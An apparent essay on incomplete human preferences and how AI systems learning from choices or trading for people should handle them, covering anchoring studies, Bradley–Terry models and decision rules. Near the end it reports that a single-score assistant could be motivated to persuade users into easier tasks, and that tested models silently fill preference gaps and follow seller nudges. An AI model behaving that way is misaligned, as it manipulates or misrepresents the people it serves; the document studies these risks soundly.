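*On the effect of anchoring on valuations* (Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof, 2020) reports a large test in which participants could see that the number was random. Each of 316 people rolled a ten-sided die twice to produce a price of up to €9.90, said whether they would sell a bottle of wine for it, and then named their lowest selling price. Those with above-median numbers asked for €6.07 on average and the others asked for €5.79, a difference that was not significant. The fifth of participants with the highest numbers asked for only 7 per cent more than the fifth with the lowest, whereas in the 2003 experiment with products the top fifth had offered two to three times as much as the bottom fifth.

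Ioannidis and colleagues also compared the results of 19 studies with real payments. They found that the number had a sizeable effect when people could have taken it as information about the good's price, and no effect when it was transparently random. Social security numbers fall into the first group, because about a third of participants in an earlier study had thought theirs was informative. But only two papers used transparently random numbers, and only one experiment in those papers used an unfamiliar good.

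This weakens the case for gaps in people's preferences. A student who can't judge a keyboard's quality may take a high number as a sign that the keyboard is good, and offer more for it. The number would then have changed her beliefs about the keyboard, but she may have had a complete ranking all along. This explanation works less well for a noise people had just heard, though some may have taken the number as a hint about what the experimenters considered fair pay.

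The effect of the order in which people priced the noises is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't require them to mistake a random number for information. It is also closer to ordinary life, where anyone comparing flats has to see one of them first. The difference was large, though it comes from a single experiment with 90 students.

### What experience of trading teaches

The gap between selling and buying prices is smaller among experienced traders of a good. They may have learned what the good is worth to them, which would suggest that their preferences were only temporarily incomplete. But a dealer who plans to resell a mug can also value it like a token, at the price she expects to get for it, without deciding how much she would enjoy owning it. She may have become a dealer because she was never reluctant to part with things. Or trading may have broken her habit of keeping what she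 has, even if she still can't rank a mug against $5.

Experiments avoid some of these problems by giving trading experience to people who did not seek it. After the dice rolls, Ioannidis and colleagues put participants into markets of two or eight people, where everyone bought in one period and sold in the other. Participants then named their lowest selling price for the wine again. The average distance between their prices and their group's original average fell from €2.06 to €1.64. In the larger markets, people gave less weight to their own earlier price. They may have been conforming, or using other people's bids to estimate the wine's shop price.

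Ariely and colleagues ran a market for the noise, in which 53 students in groups of six to eight competed by offering to listen for the least money. Some groups had first considered a price of 10 cents and others a price of $1. For a 60-second noise, the 10-cent groups asked for 67 cents on average and the $1 groups for $2.11. Over nine rounds, bids within each group moved closer together, but bids in the $1 groups did not fall towards those in the 10-cent groups. A trader who had traded in only one such market would know the going price and bid consistently, but she would have got that price from her group.

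### Telling discovery from arbitrary filling

Growing consistency could mean that people are discovering what they prefer, or that they are filling gaps arbitrarily and sticking to the result. To tell these apart, an experimenter could randomly assign people different starting points and see whether their choices converge with practice.

Suppose many tenants are unsure how many points of space would make up for losing a point of location, but think anything from about 0.4 to 2.3 is reasonable. Half first consider offers that rise from 0.4, and the other half consider offers that fall from 2.3. Many in the first group might settle on 0.8, say, and many in the second on 1.8. Everyone then chooses repeatedly between the same pairs of flats. If practice helps tenants discover what they prefer, the two groups should move closer together. If they are following the precedent of their earlier choices,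 each tenant will become more consistent, but the groups will stay apart.

The experimenter would have to keep the tenants from seeing market prices or each other's answers, because either could make the groups' answers converge without anyone learning about their own tastes. Even if the groups stayed apart, the gaps might be tentative, since some people need weeks to think about where to live. It would help to ask the tenants again a month later. Those who had discovered a preference should give much the same answers, while some of those who had relied on precedents would have forgotten them and might give a different figure. The experimenter could also ask the tenants whether the flat they keep choosing is better or just the one they chose before.

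The noise experiments contain a short version of this test, and the groups' prices remained different for all nine rounds. That favours the view that people fill the gaps arbitrarily, at least when they price an unfamiliar noise. In the lottery experiment, everyone did the first round in the same order, so if an arbitrary starting point affected them all in the same way, it would look like a shared taste. The order of the headset menus differed between sessions, so those data would allow a rough version of the test. If people's final rankings depended on which menus they saw first, at least some of the consistency they gained would have come from precedents.

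## What does an AI system get wrong if it reads these choices as a complete ranking?

Developers often can't write down exactly what they want an AI system to do, so they let it learn from people's choices. People compare pairs of options, such as two answers from a chatbot, and the developers fit a formula that gives every option a score. They then train the system to produce options with high scores. If people sometimes keep a default, put off a choice or pick arbitrarily because they have no ranking of the options, the formula wrongly treats what they did as evidence of a preference.

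### One score for each option

The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If u is an option's score, the probability that a person chooses A over B is

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(u(B) − u(A))).

This model is a complete ranking with some noise added. Two options with equal scores are each chosen half the time, and an option with a higher score is chosen more often. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes this kind of noisy rationality as the most common model of human feedback.

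Suppose the tenant chooses many times between pairs of flats. She splits evenly between A and B, so u(A) = u(B). She takes A+ over A 95 per cent of the time, so exp(u(A+) − u(A)) = 0.95/0.05 = 19, and u(A+) − u(A) = ln 19, or about 2.94. Since A and B have the same score, A+ also scores about 2.94 more than B, and the formula predicts that she will take A+ over B 95 per cent of the time. But a tenant with a gap in her preferences may still split evenly between A+ and B, or put off the choice.

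If she does split evenly, no set of scores can match her choices. With equal numbers of all three comparisons, the best-fitting scores give these predictions:

| Comparison | Her choices | Best fit |
|---|---|---|
| A+ over A | 95% | 79% |
| A+ over B | 50% | 66% |
| B over A | 50% | 66% |

The fitted scores place B between A and A+, a ranking she has never expressed, and they understate the one preference she is sure of.

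The same choices could also come from a group in which nobody has a gap in their preferences. If half the people care mostly about location and half mostly about space, the group will split evenly between A and B, and also between A+ and B. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise comparisons cannot identify the different types of people in such a group, and that researchers need rankings of three or more options. To find one person's gaps, developers have to ask that person several related questions.

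There is still a good reason to use a single score. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) compares it with a more flexible model that estimates the result of each pair separately. With K options, each option appears in K − 1 pairs, all of which help to estimate its score. The flexible model's upper bound on error is larger by a factor of order √K, or very roughly ten times with 100 options. This calculation assumes that true scores exist, but that assumption may often cause little error. Nielsen and Rigotti, who found gaps in only about 3 per cent of comparisons, think that forced choices between simple gambles probably approximate people's tastes fairly well. The errors should be larger where options involve hard trade-offs.

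### What deferrals, defaults and prices do to the scores

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on people's comparisons of short video clips. People could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or say they could not compare them. The researchers counted a tie as half a vote for each clip but left out any pair that people could not compare. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) report in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* that leaving such pairs out is still the most common approach.

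Suppose the tenant defers whenever two flats involve a trade-off, and the developers drop those answers, leaving only choices between a flat and a plainly better one. She takes the flat with an extra point of location 95 per cent of the time, and the one with an extra point of space 90 per cent of the time. If the system adds up a score for each feature, a point of location adds ln 19, or 2.94, and a point of space adds ln 9, or 2.20. Flat A has three more points of location than B and three fewer points of space, so it scores 2.24 more. The system therefore predicts that she will choose A over B 90 per cent of the time, although she has always declined to choose between them. The scores for location and space may measure only how reliably she notices each kind of improvement.

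Dropping these answers can also waste questions. Christiano and colleagues trained several scoring models and showed people pairs of clips on which the models disagreed. If a person can't compare such a pair, nothing is added to the database and the models still disagree, so the system may keep asking about similar pairs.

Dropping ties is less harmful when the ties are real and not gaps in the preferences. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) describes a data set in which the researchers discarded ties and kept only 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons. A fixed rule had produced the labels by checking up to four qualities in order and stopping at the first difference, so none of the discarded ties was a gap. When people make the comparisons, a dropped answer could be either a tie or a gap.

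Defaults cause a different error, because the system records a choice that may not reflect a preference. In the car insurance study, 75 per cent of drivers chose the full right to sue in Pennsylvania, where it was the default, but only 20 per cent did in New Jersey, where it was not. A system that used log odds to turn these shares into scores would put the full right 1.10 above the limited one in Pennsylvania and 1.39 below it in New Jersey. If the drivers had similar tastes and faced similar prices, a system trained in one state would give bad advice in the other.

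Ignoring the default can also hide a real preference. Because the tenant keeps the flat she has, her choices among A, B and A+ can form a cycle. If the system's data includes those three choices equally often but not where she was living, each flat is chosen as often as it is rejected. The best-fitting scores are then all equal, so they don't show that she prefers A+ to A.

When a system learns from prices, its error depends on whether the person was buying or selling. Take the student whose valuation band runs from $2 to $8. A system that learned only from her sales, all above $8, would buy her a mug for $6. One that learned only from her purchases, all below $2, would sell it for $3. She doesn't rank either trade below doing nothing, but together they would leave her $3 poorer and still without a mug. Averaging her prices to get $5 doesn't solve the problem, because the system would then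 expect her to sell a mug for $6, which she would refuse to do.

### The same trades, different interests

Even if the system has recorded the student both buying and selling, and can predict every trade she will make, it still can't determine what is good for her. Loss aversion predicts the same prices if a mug is worth $4 to her and she counts losses double. She would then refuse to sell her mug for $6 or buy one for $3, as she would if her preferences had a gap. Whether making those trades for her would help her depends on why she refuses them.

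| Why she refuses | If the system sold her mug for $6 | If it bought her a mug for $3 |
|---|---|---|
| She overestimates how much a loss will matter to her | $2 better off | $1 better off |
| Losses really do matter twice as much to her | $2 worse off | $2 worse off |
| She has a gap from $2 to $8 | Neither better nor worse in her view | Neither better nor worse in her view |

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed how general this problem is. It divides an explanation of someone's behaviour into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions, including any biases and mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is some planner that connects them. For example, the student who keeps her mug might want to be rid of it and always do the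 opposite of what she wants.

It is natural to reply that the system should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation, and find that this doesn't help. Three absurd explanations are always among the simplest:

- The person wants nothing and acts from fixed habits.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do.
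- The person wants the exact opposite and always makes the worst choice.

For any sensible explanation of a person's choices, there is another about as simple in which both the person's wants and their way of planning are reversed. A realistic explanation is probably more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to specify the strength of every bias. For example, it would have to explain why an arbitrary number affected what students would pay for chocolate more than what they would pay for wine.

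Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs assume a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly, and they argue only informally that realistic explanations are more complicated. But more data would not change the main result, because the system in their model already predicts the person perfectly. They conclude that the system also needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they go wrong, and that it can't learn these from observation alone.

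We can easily accept that people usually pick the better option when one is plainly better, and this assumption rules out the mirror images. It doesn't tell us why the student refuses to sell, because she could get easy choices right with either loss aversion or a gap in her preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann also assume that everyone has a reward function, and therefore a complete ranking, so allowing for gaps adds more possible explanations. Asking the student whether she can rank the mug against $6 would help, but only if we assume that she knows the answer and will report it honestly.

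### A ranking that never overrules a choice

A system can avoid some of these errors by inferring less. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, proposed a rule for judging people's welfare when their choices are inconsistent. Roughly, x ranks above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. If the person sometimes chooses x and sometimes y when both are available, the rule leaves the two options unranked.

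The rule works well for the tenant if the system can see her choices from every starting point. She keeps whichever option she already has when choosing between A and B, or between A+ and B, so the rule leaves both pairs unranked. She never chooses A when A+ is available, so the rule ranks A+ above A. This matches her own judgements exactly, and the system does not need to assume that she follows status quo maintenance.

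For the student, the rule reproduces her valuation band. It would do the same if she were loss averse, because she would make the same trades. The system can't tell from the rule which explanation is true, but the rule keeps it from relying on either. Bernheim and Rangel show that, under weak assumptions, the rule's ranking contains no cycles, and that no other welfare criterion can rank more pairs without sometimes overruling a choice.

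Applying the rule to real data is harder. A system that has only seen the tenant while she lives in A has never seen her choose B over A, so it will wrongly rank A higher. The rule needs to cover what she would choose in other situations, including those with a different default. The rule also works only if she chooses something. If she always defers when A and B are both available, she never chooses either, and a literal reading of the rule would rank each above the other. The system would have to treat such pairs as unranked.

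Mistakes cause the opposite problem. Suppose the tenant prefers A+ to A but picks A by mistake 5 per cent of the time. The chance that she makes no mistakes is 36 per cent in 20 choices and 0.6 per cent in 100. A single mistake makes the rule leave the two flats unranked, so with enough data it might rank almost nothing.

For example, developers could ignore options that people choose less than 10 per cent of the time, or leave out choices made by people who misunderstood the task. Bernheim and Rangel accept that their rule often can't rank two options, but say it allows "principled refinements". However, deciding which choices to leave out requires the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann had in mind.

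### Letting people record that they can't decide

Another approach is to give people a way to report indecision and then model when they use it. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney, given each patient's age, drinking and number of young dependents. In a first study with 15 questions, 60 people had to pick a patient, while another 62 could flip a coin instead.

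People used the coin for 275 of their 930 answers. Dropping those answers doesn't reproduce what people did when they had to choose, and neither does counting each one as half a vote for each patient.

| Group and method | Share of votes for the more popular patient |
|---|---|
| Forced to choose | 83% |
| Free to flip a coin, flips dropped | 89% |
| Free to flip a coin, flips split evenly | 77% |

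McElfresh and colleagues found that both differences from the forced group were statistically significant. If the two groups had similar views, forced choice would have turned about 71 per cent of the coin flips into votes for the more popular patient. Many people who chose the coin apparently leaned towards one patient but didn't want to act on that preference.

An indecisive answer need not mean a gap in someone's preferences. In one comparison, two patients needed a kidney and were identical except that one had three drinks a week and the other four. People who had to choose between them overwhelmingly picked the one who drank less, but when they could flip a coin instead, most preferred to. They could evidently tell the patients apart, but may have thought one drink was an unfair basis for the decision, or may not have wanted the responsibility.

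The researchers then built five models of indecision. In each, a person gives a score to every possible answer, including the coin, and answers with higher scores are more likely. People in the different models are indecisive when:

- the two options are close in overall value;
- they are far apart in overall value;
- both are bad;
- both are good; or
- neither is better in every respect.

Only the last of these, the conflict model, represents the tenant's kind of gap. The table shows how often she would be indecisive under the conflict model and the closeness model. It assumes that each point of location or space adds 3 to a flat's value, and it uses illustrative thresholds.

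| Pair | Indecisive because options are close | Indecisive because of conflict |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 58% | over 99% |
| A+ and A | 12% | 5% |
| A+ and B | 12% | over 99% |

A small improvement to one option settles most choices between close options, but not those between conflicting ones. A system could therefore ask the tenant about all three pairs to learn which model suits her.

In their second study, McElfresh and colleagues gave each person 40 questions, fitted the models to half of the answers and tested them on the other half. Among the 106 people who used the coin at least once, the closeness model predicted best for 29, and the model based on both options being good predicted best for 22. A neural network, which doesn't explain why people are indecisive, predicted best for 30, and the conflict model for none. This is evidence against conflict as the usual reason for flipping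 a coin to decide who gets a kidney. But it is a weak test for gaps in preferences generally, because the conflict model required one patient to be better on all three features, and the coin may have appealed to people who cared about fairness.

Drago and colleagues offer a more recent model that allows for gaps in people's preferences. People can answer that the first option is better, the second is better, the two are equal, or they are incomparable. Each option has a score for every objective, such as speed and safety for a self-driving car. In the model, people are more likely to prefer one option when the total difference in the scores is larger, and more likely to call the options incomparable when the differences vary more from one objective to another.

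The tenant scores A 3 points higher than B on location and 3 points lower on space, so the standard deviation of the two differences is 3. For A+ and B the differences are 4 and −3, with a standard deviation of 3.5. For A+ and A they are 1 and 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Improving A therefore slightly increases the conflict with B, while the choice between A+ and A remains easy. With a single objective and two permitted answers, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

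The extra detail makes learning harder. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, fitting any model that treats conflict as they require is a non-convex problem, so a standard algorithm may settle on a solution that isn't the best. Developers must also know the number of objectives in advance. With two, the answers identify the separate scores, but not which objective is which or how strongly they conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of scores can predict the same answers.

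Drago and colleagues' work is mostly theoretical, and they have not shown that people use the "incomparable" label as their model requires. They motivate the work with the deferral experiments of Tversky and Shafir and of Dhar, but later replications put the central finding of those experiments in doubt. They also cite Costa-Gomes and colleagues, who acknowledge that deferral alone can't identify incomplete preferences. The latter suggest letting people answer "I don't know" and return to the question after more thought. This would give an AI system better data than a single "incomparable" label, because the later answers could show which options people had become able to compare.

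A machine's abstention is different from a person's inability to rank options. A system may decline to predict a choice because it has too little data, even though the person has a firm ranking. It may also be confident that the person has no ranking. *Bounded-Abstention Pairwise Learning to Rank* (2025) sorts pairs, such as two job candidates, into first better, second better or tied. None of these labels would show that a recruiter could not rank the candidates.

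An AI system may fill in gaps in people's preferences even when people state those gaps openly. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four language models people's rankings and asked questions that the rankings did not always settle. The models did much worse on the unsettled questions, and in several settings they almost never identified them as having no answer. When the rankings did not settle which of two bundles of items was better, all four models nearly always favoured the bundle with the best single item, even if it contained only that item and the other contained 20. They rarely flagged this as an assumption.

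Offering "there is not enough information to decide" as an answer helped on some tasks. On questions about partial rankings, it made Gemini-2.5-Pro better at recognising unsettled pairs, but Claude-4.5-Sonnet also chose it for pairs that the stated ranking did settle. Even without this option, GPT-5.2 sometimes stopped searching too early and called two items incomparable when a chain of stated preferences connected them. Newer models may do better, but a developer would still need to test whether a model misses unsettled pairs and whether it treats settled pairs as unsettled.

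## How should a system act for someone whose preferences have gaps?

A system that recognises that someone has no settled preference between two options still has to decide how to act. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, warn against filling this gap by scoring the options. A system that did so would reliably promote some outcomes over others before the person had formed a preference between them. For example, it might steer people towards particular careers because its designers had programmed it to rate those careers highest. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a good assistant would instead help the person make an informed choice and stay agnostic about which option is best.

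This advice suits a choice of career better than an offer that expires in a minute. People may also have software buy and sell for them so that they don't have to decide each time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single score for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to weigh quality against cost or time against comfort. But the experiments on prices suggest that some people have no exact value even for a mug.

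### Six rules

*Choices Without Preferences* proposes splitting the theory of rational choice in two, with one part about preferences and another, "implementation theory", about how to act on them when they have gaps. A system acting for someone else needs the second part too. It could follow any of these rules:

| Rule | What the system must know | What the rule prevents | What it costs | Who gains influence |
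|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the status quo | What the person has, and what she ranks above it | Swapping down in steps to something worse | Missed gains | Whoever sets the default |
| Choose at random | Which options she can't rank | Constant favour for one option | Losses over repeated trades | Anyone who can add options to the list |
| Follow earlier picks | Her past choices, and which of them apply | Trades that contradict each other | An arbitrary first pick lasts | Whoever makes the first offer |
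| Use one value, such as the midpoint | Both ends of her valuation band | Trades that contradict each other | The system settles what she has not | Whoever picks the value |
| Ask or wait | Whether more thought or information could help | Acting before she has made up her mind | Time, and offers that lapse | Whoever supplies the information |
| Hand the choice back | When she is available, and what she needs to know | Decisions made without her | Her time and effort | The person, and whoever presents the options |

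A system that asks a person what she prefers is trying to learn a ranking that she has or could form. If it hands the choice back to her instead, it lets her pick on the assumption that she has no such ranking.

### An invented trading case

Suppose a software agent trades for a collector who owns one copy of a board game and doesn't want a second. Her valuation band for the game runs from $7 to $11, so she would sell it for $12 or buy a replacement for $6. Someone offers $9 for her copy.

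If this is the only offer, no rule can harm her, because she ranks neither the game nor the $9 above the other. The midpoint rule doesn't determine whether the agent should sell, because the midpoint is exactly $9. At $9.01 the agent would sell, although the collector would still rank neither option above the other. The midpoint also depends on which mean the designer uses. The geometric mean of $7 and $11 is about $8.77, so an agent that used it would sell for $9.

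Waiting helps only if the gap is tentative and might close with thought. Suppose the collector would eventually settle on either $7 or $11, with equal chances. Selling now for $9 would gain or lose her $2. If she waits and the offer stays open, she will sell only if she settles on $7, so waiting is worth $1 on average. If there is an even chance that the offer will lapse, waiting is worth 50 cents.

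A second offer can turn a harmless choice into a loss. Suppose the agent sells her game for $9, and someone then offers to sell her an identical copy for $10. If the agent buys it, she has a game again but is $1 poorer. Now suppose the agent keeps her game, and the second copy costs $8. Selling the first copy and buying the second would have left her with a game and an extra $1. Both outcomes are dominated, because she could have had something she ranks higher.

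The table covers an agent that considers one offer at a time. If the agent follows earlier picks but there are none, it tosses a coin.

| Rule | $9 offered for her copy | Next, a copy on sale for $10 | Or a copy on sale for $8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the status quo | Refuses | Safe | Misses $1 |
| Toss a coin each time | Sells half the time | Loses $1 a quarter of the time | Misses $1 half the time |
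| Follow earlier picks | Sells half the time | Safe | Misses $1 half the time |
| Use the $9 midpoint | Tie | Safe | Misses $1 if it keeps her copy on a tie |
| Ask or wait | Keeps her copy for now | Safe if she still can't decide | Misses $1 if the first offer has lapsed |
| Hand the choice back | She picks | Loses $1 if she picks both trades | Misses $1 if she picks her copy |

Tossing a coin is the most dangerous rule if a dealer discovers it. The dealer could repeatedly buy the game for just over $7 and sell it back for just under $11. Each round trip would take about four offers and cost the collector nearly $4, so 100 offers would cost her about $100.

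An agent that follows its earlier picks avoids this, because selling for $9 commits it to treating the game as worth no more than $9. But a dealer could exploit the rule by making a low first offer. If the agent happens to sell for $7.25, it must sell any later copy for $7.50, which is near the bottom of the collector's band. In the simulations in *Choices Without Preferences*, forgetting was the main weakness of following precedents. Software can keep a complete log, but it may then hold her to an arbitrary pick from years ago.

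The log also allows a simpler safeguard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Elliott Thornley's point that someone with gaps in their preferences can avoid money pumps by never accepting an offer they rank below one they have already turned down. When the agent sells the game for $9, it turns down the option of keeping the game. Buying it back for $10 would leave the collector with the game and $1 less, which is worse than having kept it, so the agent refuses. This check prevents the $1 loss even if the agent makes its choices by tossing a coin.

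The agent has to consider the offers together to find the missed gain, since looking back at past offers doesn't help. Selling for $9 and buying for $8 gives the collector a game plus $1, which she ranks above the game alone, so even an agent that follows status quo maintenance would accept the pair. A program that watches many markets can find such pairs more easily than a person can.

Some gains depend on making many trades, even if no single pair of offers stands out. Suppose the collector has the same band for several games, and any value that is right for one is right for all. The agent can sell a game she owns for $10.50 and buy one she lacks for $7.50. If a game is worth v dollars to her, the sale gains her 10.50 − v and the purchase gains her v − 7.50. Together they gain her $3, whatever v is. An agent that uses the $9 midpoint makes both trades, while one that applies status quo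 maintenance to each offer separately makes neither. *Why Not Subagents?* raises a similar objection, which matters more for an agent that handles hundreds of offers than for a person who sells one mug.

All these sums depend on one copy of a game being as good as another. If the collector is attached to her own copy, selling it and buying another for $1 less may not be a gain. In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel discusses a view on which such attachment can be rational.

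### Public goods and the smallest valuation

Governments also have to act for people who can't put an exact value on what is at stake. In cost-benefit analysis, officials add up the monetary value of everyone's gains and losses from a project. They can value an environmental loss by the compensation people would accept for it (WTA) or the amount people would pay to prevent it (WTP), and the choice between the two can reverse the result.

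Imagine a marsh near 100,000 households. Each would pay at most $20 to have the marsh, or $2 million in total. In Horowitz and McConnell's review, WTA for public goods averaged about ten times WTP, so suppose each would want $200 to give the marsh up, or $20 million in total. If the marsh exists, draining it for a road would bring benefits worth $5 million. If someone has already drained it, restoring it would cost $5 million.

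| Value that officials use | If the marsh exists | If the marsh is already drained |
|---|---|---|
| WTP ($2 million) | Drain it | Leave it drained |
| WTA ($20 million) | Keep it | Restore it |
| WTA for losses and WTP for gains | Keep it | Leave it drained |
| Midpoint ($11 million) | Keep it | Restore it |

Even with a ratio of 2.60, the median across all the experiments in the review, WTA would be $5.2 million, just enough to save the marsh.

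In the book chapter *The Trouble with Welfare Economics*, Mandler (2025) says that applied economists avoid the problem by counting only people's smallest valuations, and that this slants policy against public goods. In the marsh example, officials who did this would drain an existing marsh and never restore a drained one.

Whether this is a bias depends on why the two figures differ. If households ask for $200 because they misunderstood the question or objected to putting a price on the marsh, $20 could be the better estimate of what it is worth to them. But if they consider any value from $20 to $200 reasonable, counting only the $20 gives the marsh the lowest value in that range.

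Using the whole band makes it harder to reach a verdict. If draining the marsh would bring benefits of anywhere between $2 million and $20 million, both keeping and draining it count as efficient. Mandler (2014), in *Indecisiveness in behavioral welfare economics*, found a similar problem with rules like Bernheim and Rangel's, which rank one option above another only if the person's choices never conflict. If people's preferences vary even a little with the circumstances in which they choose, every way of sharing out goods can be Pareto optimal, meaning that no change would make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. An official who needed everyone's approval would then have no grounds for changing anything.

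In the introduction to the 2025 book, Mandler suggests a way to avoid this problem without knowing people's preferences. When a policy harms people, the government should compensate them so that they can still make the trades they made before. If that isn't feasible, it can limit changes in the prices households face, while firms face prices that encourage efficient production.

A trading agent could apply the same idea by making its sales reversible. It might sell the collector's game for $9 with a right to buy it back at the same price. She could then return to where she started, although a buyer would probably pay less on those terms. This works less well for a marsh, which may take decades to recover.

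### Who sets the status quo?

Valuing losses at WTA and gains at WTP applies status quo maintenance to public decisions. This rule protects the marsh while it exists, but if a developer drains it overnight, the same rule favors leaving it drained. The developer would then have decided the matter for the households, even though their preferences would be the same as before.

The same can happen to someone who uses an AI agent. A company might enrol her in a paid plan after a free trial, and an agent that keeps the status quo would then keep the plan unless she clearly preferred to cancel. Her agent could guard against this by counting something as the status quo only if she had chosen it, or at least knowingly accepted it. It would then need a record of what she has and how she came to have it.

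Dean notes that governments and firms have used defaults to improve people's decisions, on the grounds that this is a benign form of paternalism. For someone with a gap in her preferences, the default may well be harmless by her own standards, but it could matter a great deal to sellers. If a million shoppers used the same agent for one comparison each, and 3 per cent of them couldn't rank the products, as happened with Nielsen and Rigotti's gambles, the default would decide 30,000 purchases.

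On the other hand, status quo maintenance requires less of the agent than most other rules. The agent doesn't need a fair price or a record of every past choice. It also doesn't need to know whether the collector turns down $9 because of a gap in her preferences or because she hates losing things, unless it means to correct her overestimate of the loss.

If the agent chooses at random, no seller gains a lasting advantage from being the default. But if it picks from a list of products, a seller could list ten versions of the same game against a rival's one and be chosen ten times out of eleven. Picking a seller first, and then one of that seller's products, would prevent this unless the seller opened several shops.

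### Agents with leanings of their own

An AI agent may not follow the rule its designers chose. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) presents ABxLab, which runs consumer choice experiments on AI agents by varying prices, ratings, product order and short texts meant to nudge the agent. According to *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), these experiments produced large and predictable shifts in the agents' choices.

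*A Cue's Hidden Price* estimates how much sellers can influence AI shoppers by setting a seller's cue against a price difference in the same trial. Suppose a label such as "bestseller" has as much effect on an agent as a $1.50 discount. The agent would pay $8 for a labelled game when an identical one without the label cost $7. The buyer would be $1 worse off, even if she could rank every pair of options.

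The paper also found that agents tended to favour options early in a list. A language model told to pick any unranked option may therefore keep picking the first one, and sellers would have a reason to pay for that position. A designer who wants random choices should have the software draw a random number instead of leaving the pick to the model.

Defaults may also influence agents directly. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) takes an online shopping experiment first done with people and repeats it on AI agents that operate a screen. It tests default options and information about what other shoppers do, and compares agents with different reasoning settings. If agents tend to accept pre-selected options, a seller could choose for the buyer by setting the default.

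Language models may also have a status quo bias or an omission bias, which is a tendency to judge harm from doing nothing less severely than the same harm from acting. *CogBias* (2026) includes both in its work on measuring and reducing bias in language models, because models may have to weigh action against inaction, for instance when recommending medical treatment. *OMIT the Action* (2026) is about measuring omission bias independently of how a question is framed.

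An agent with a bias towards inaction could appear to follow status quo maintenance. Designers could tell the two apart by making offers outside the person's band. An agent that follows the rule will sell the collector's game for $12, while a biased one may refuse. Designers could also use the test that separates the two in people, by arranging for a sale to go ahead unless the agent stops it. At $9, only an agent that follows the rule will stop the sale.

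### Who should choose the rule?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow standards that suit their social role and that the people affected agree on. Several later papers take up the idea, including *Positive Alignment* (2026), which says that such standards may sometimes override what people prefer in order to support them better. Where someone has a gap, there is no preference to override, so it should be easier to justify letting a standard decide. For example, a standard for trading agents might forbid them to favour sellers who pay the agents' developer.

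*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) agrees that alignment shouldn't mean matching preferences, but doubts that negotiation is the answer, since people with harmful values could write them into the standard. It proposes a fixed minimum that no system may violate, with plenty of room for different values above it. That minimum might stop an agent from selling stolen goods, but it wouldn't help the collector's agent decide whether to take $9.

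The simplest approach is to let the person decide, but asking her isn't neutral either, because the question can influence her choice. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly by interacting with a system. If we judge a system only by whether it satisfies the preferences people express, we can't tell whether it respected their choices or shaped what they came to want. The collector might answer differently if her agent asked "Would you like to keep your game?" instead of "Would you like $9 for it?", and mean her answer either way. Developers could randomly vary the wording across many users to measure how much it changes their answers.

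Handing every choice back would also defeat the purpose of having an agent. Choices about a career or a home are important enough to justify asking the person, who may have reasons the system doesn't know about. For small trades, the collector could instead give the agent a figure, such as "sell for anything over $9 this month". The agent would then avoid contradictory trades and take many of the gains that status quo maintenance misses, using a value she picked herself. The time limit matters because people and the world keep changing after a system records their preferences, as *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out about preference data used in training.

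Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a similar limit on the system's own preferences. If a general-purpose assistant scored its success at every task on a single scale, it would have an incentive to persuade its user to give it easier tasks. They suggest it rank all the outcomes within a task but not rank outcomes from different tasks against each other. The collector's agent would then try to get a good price this month but would have no reason to talk her into renewing the instruction. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to do this at scale.

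The collector may be no better at ranking these rules than at ranking her game against $9. But she can pick a rule once and change it later, which is less work than deciding on every offer herself.
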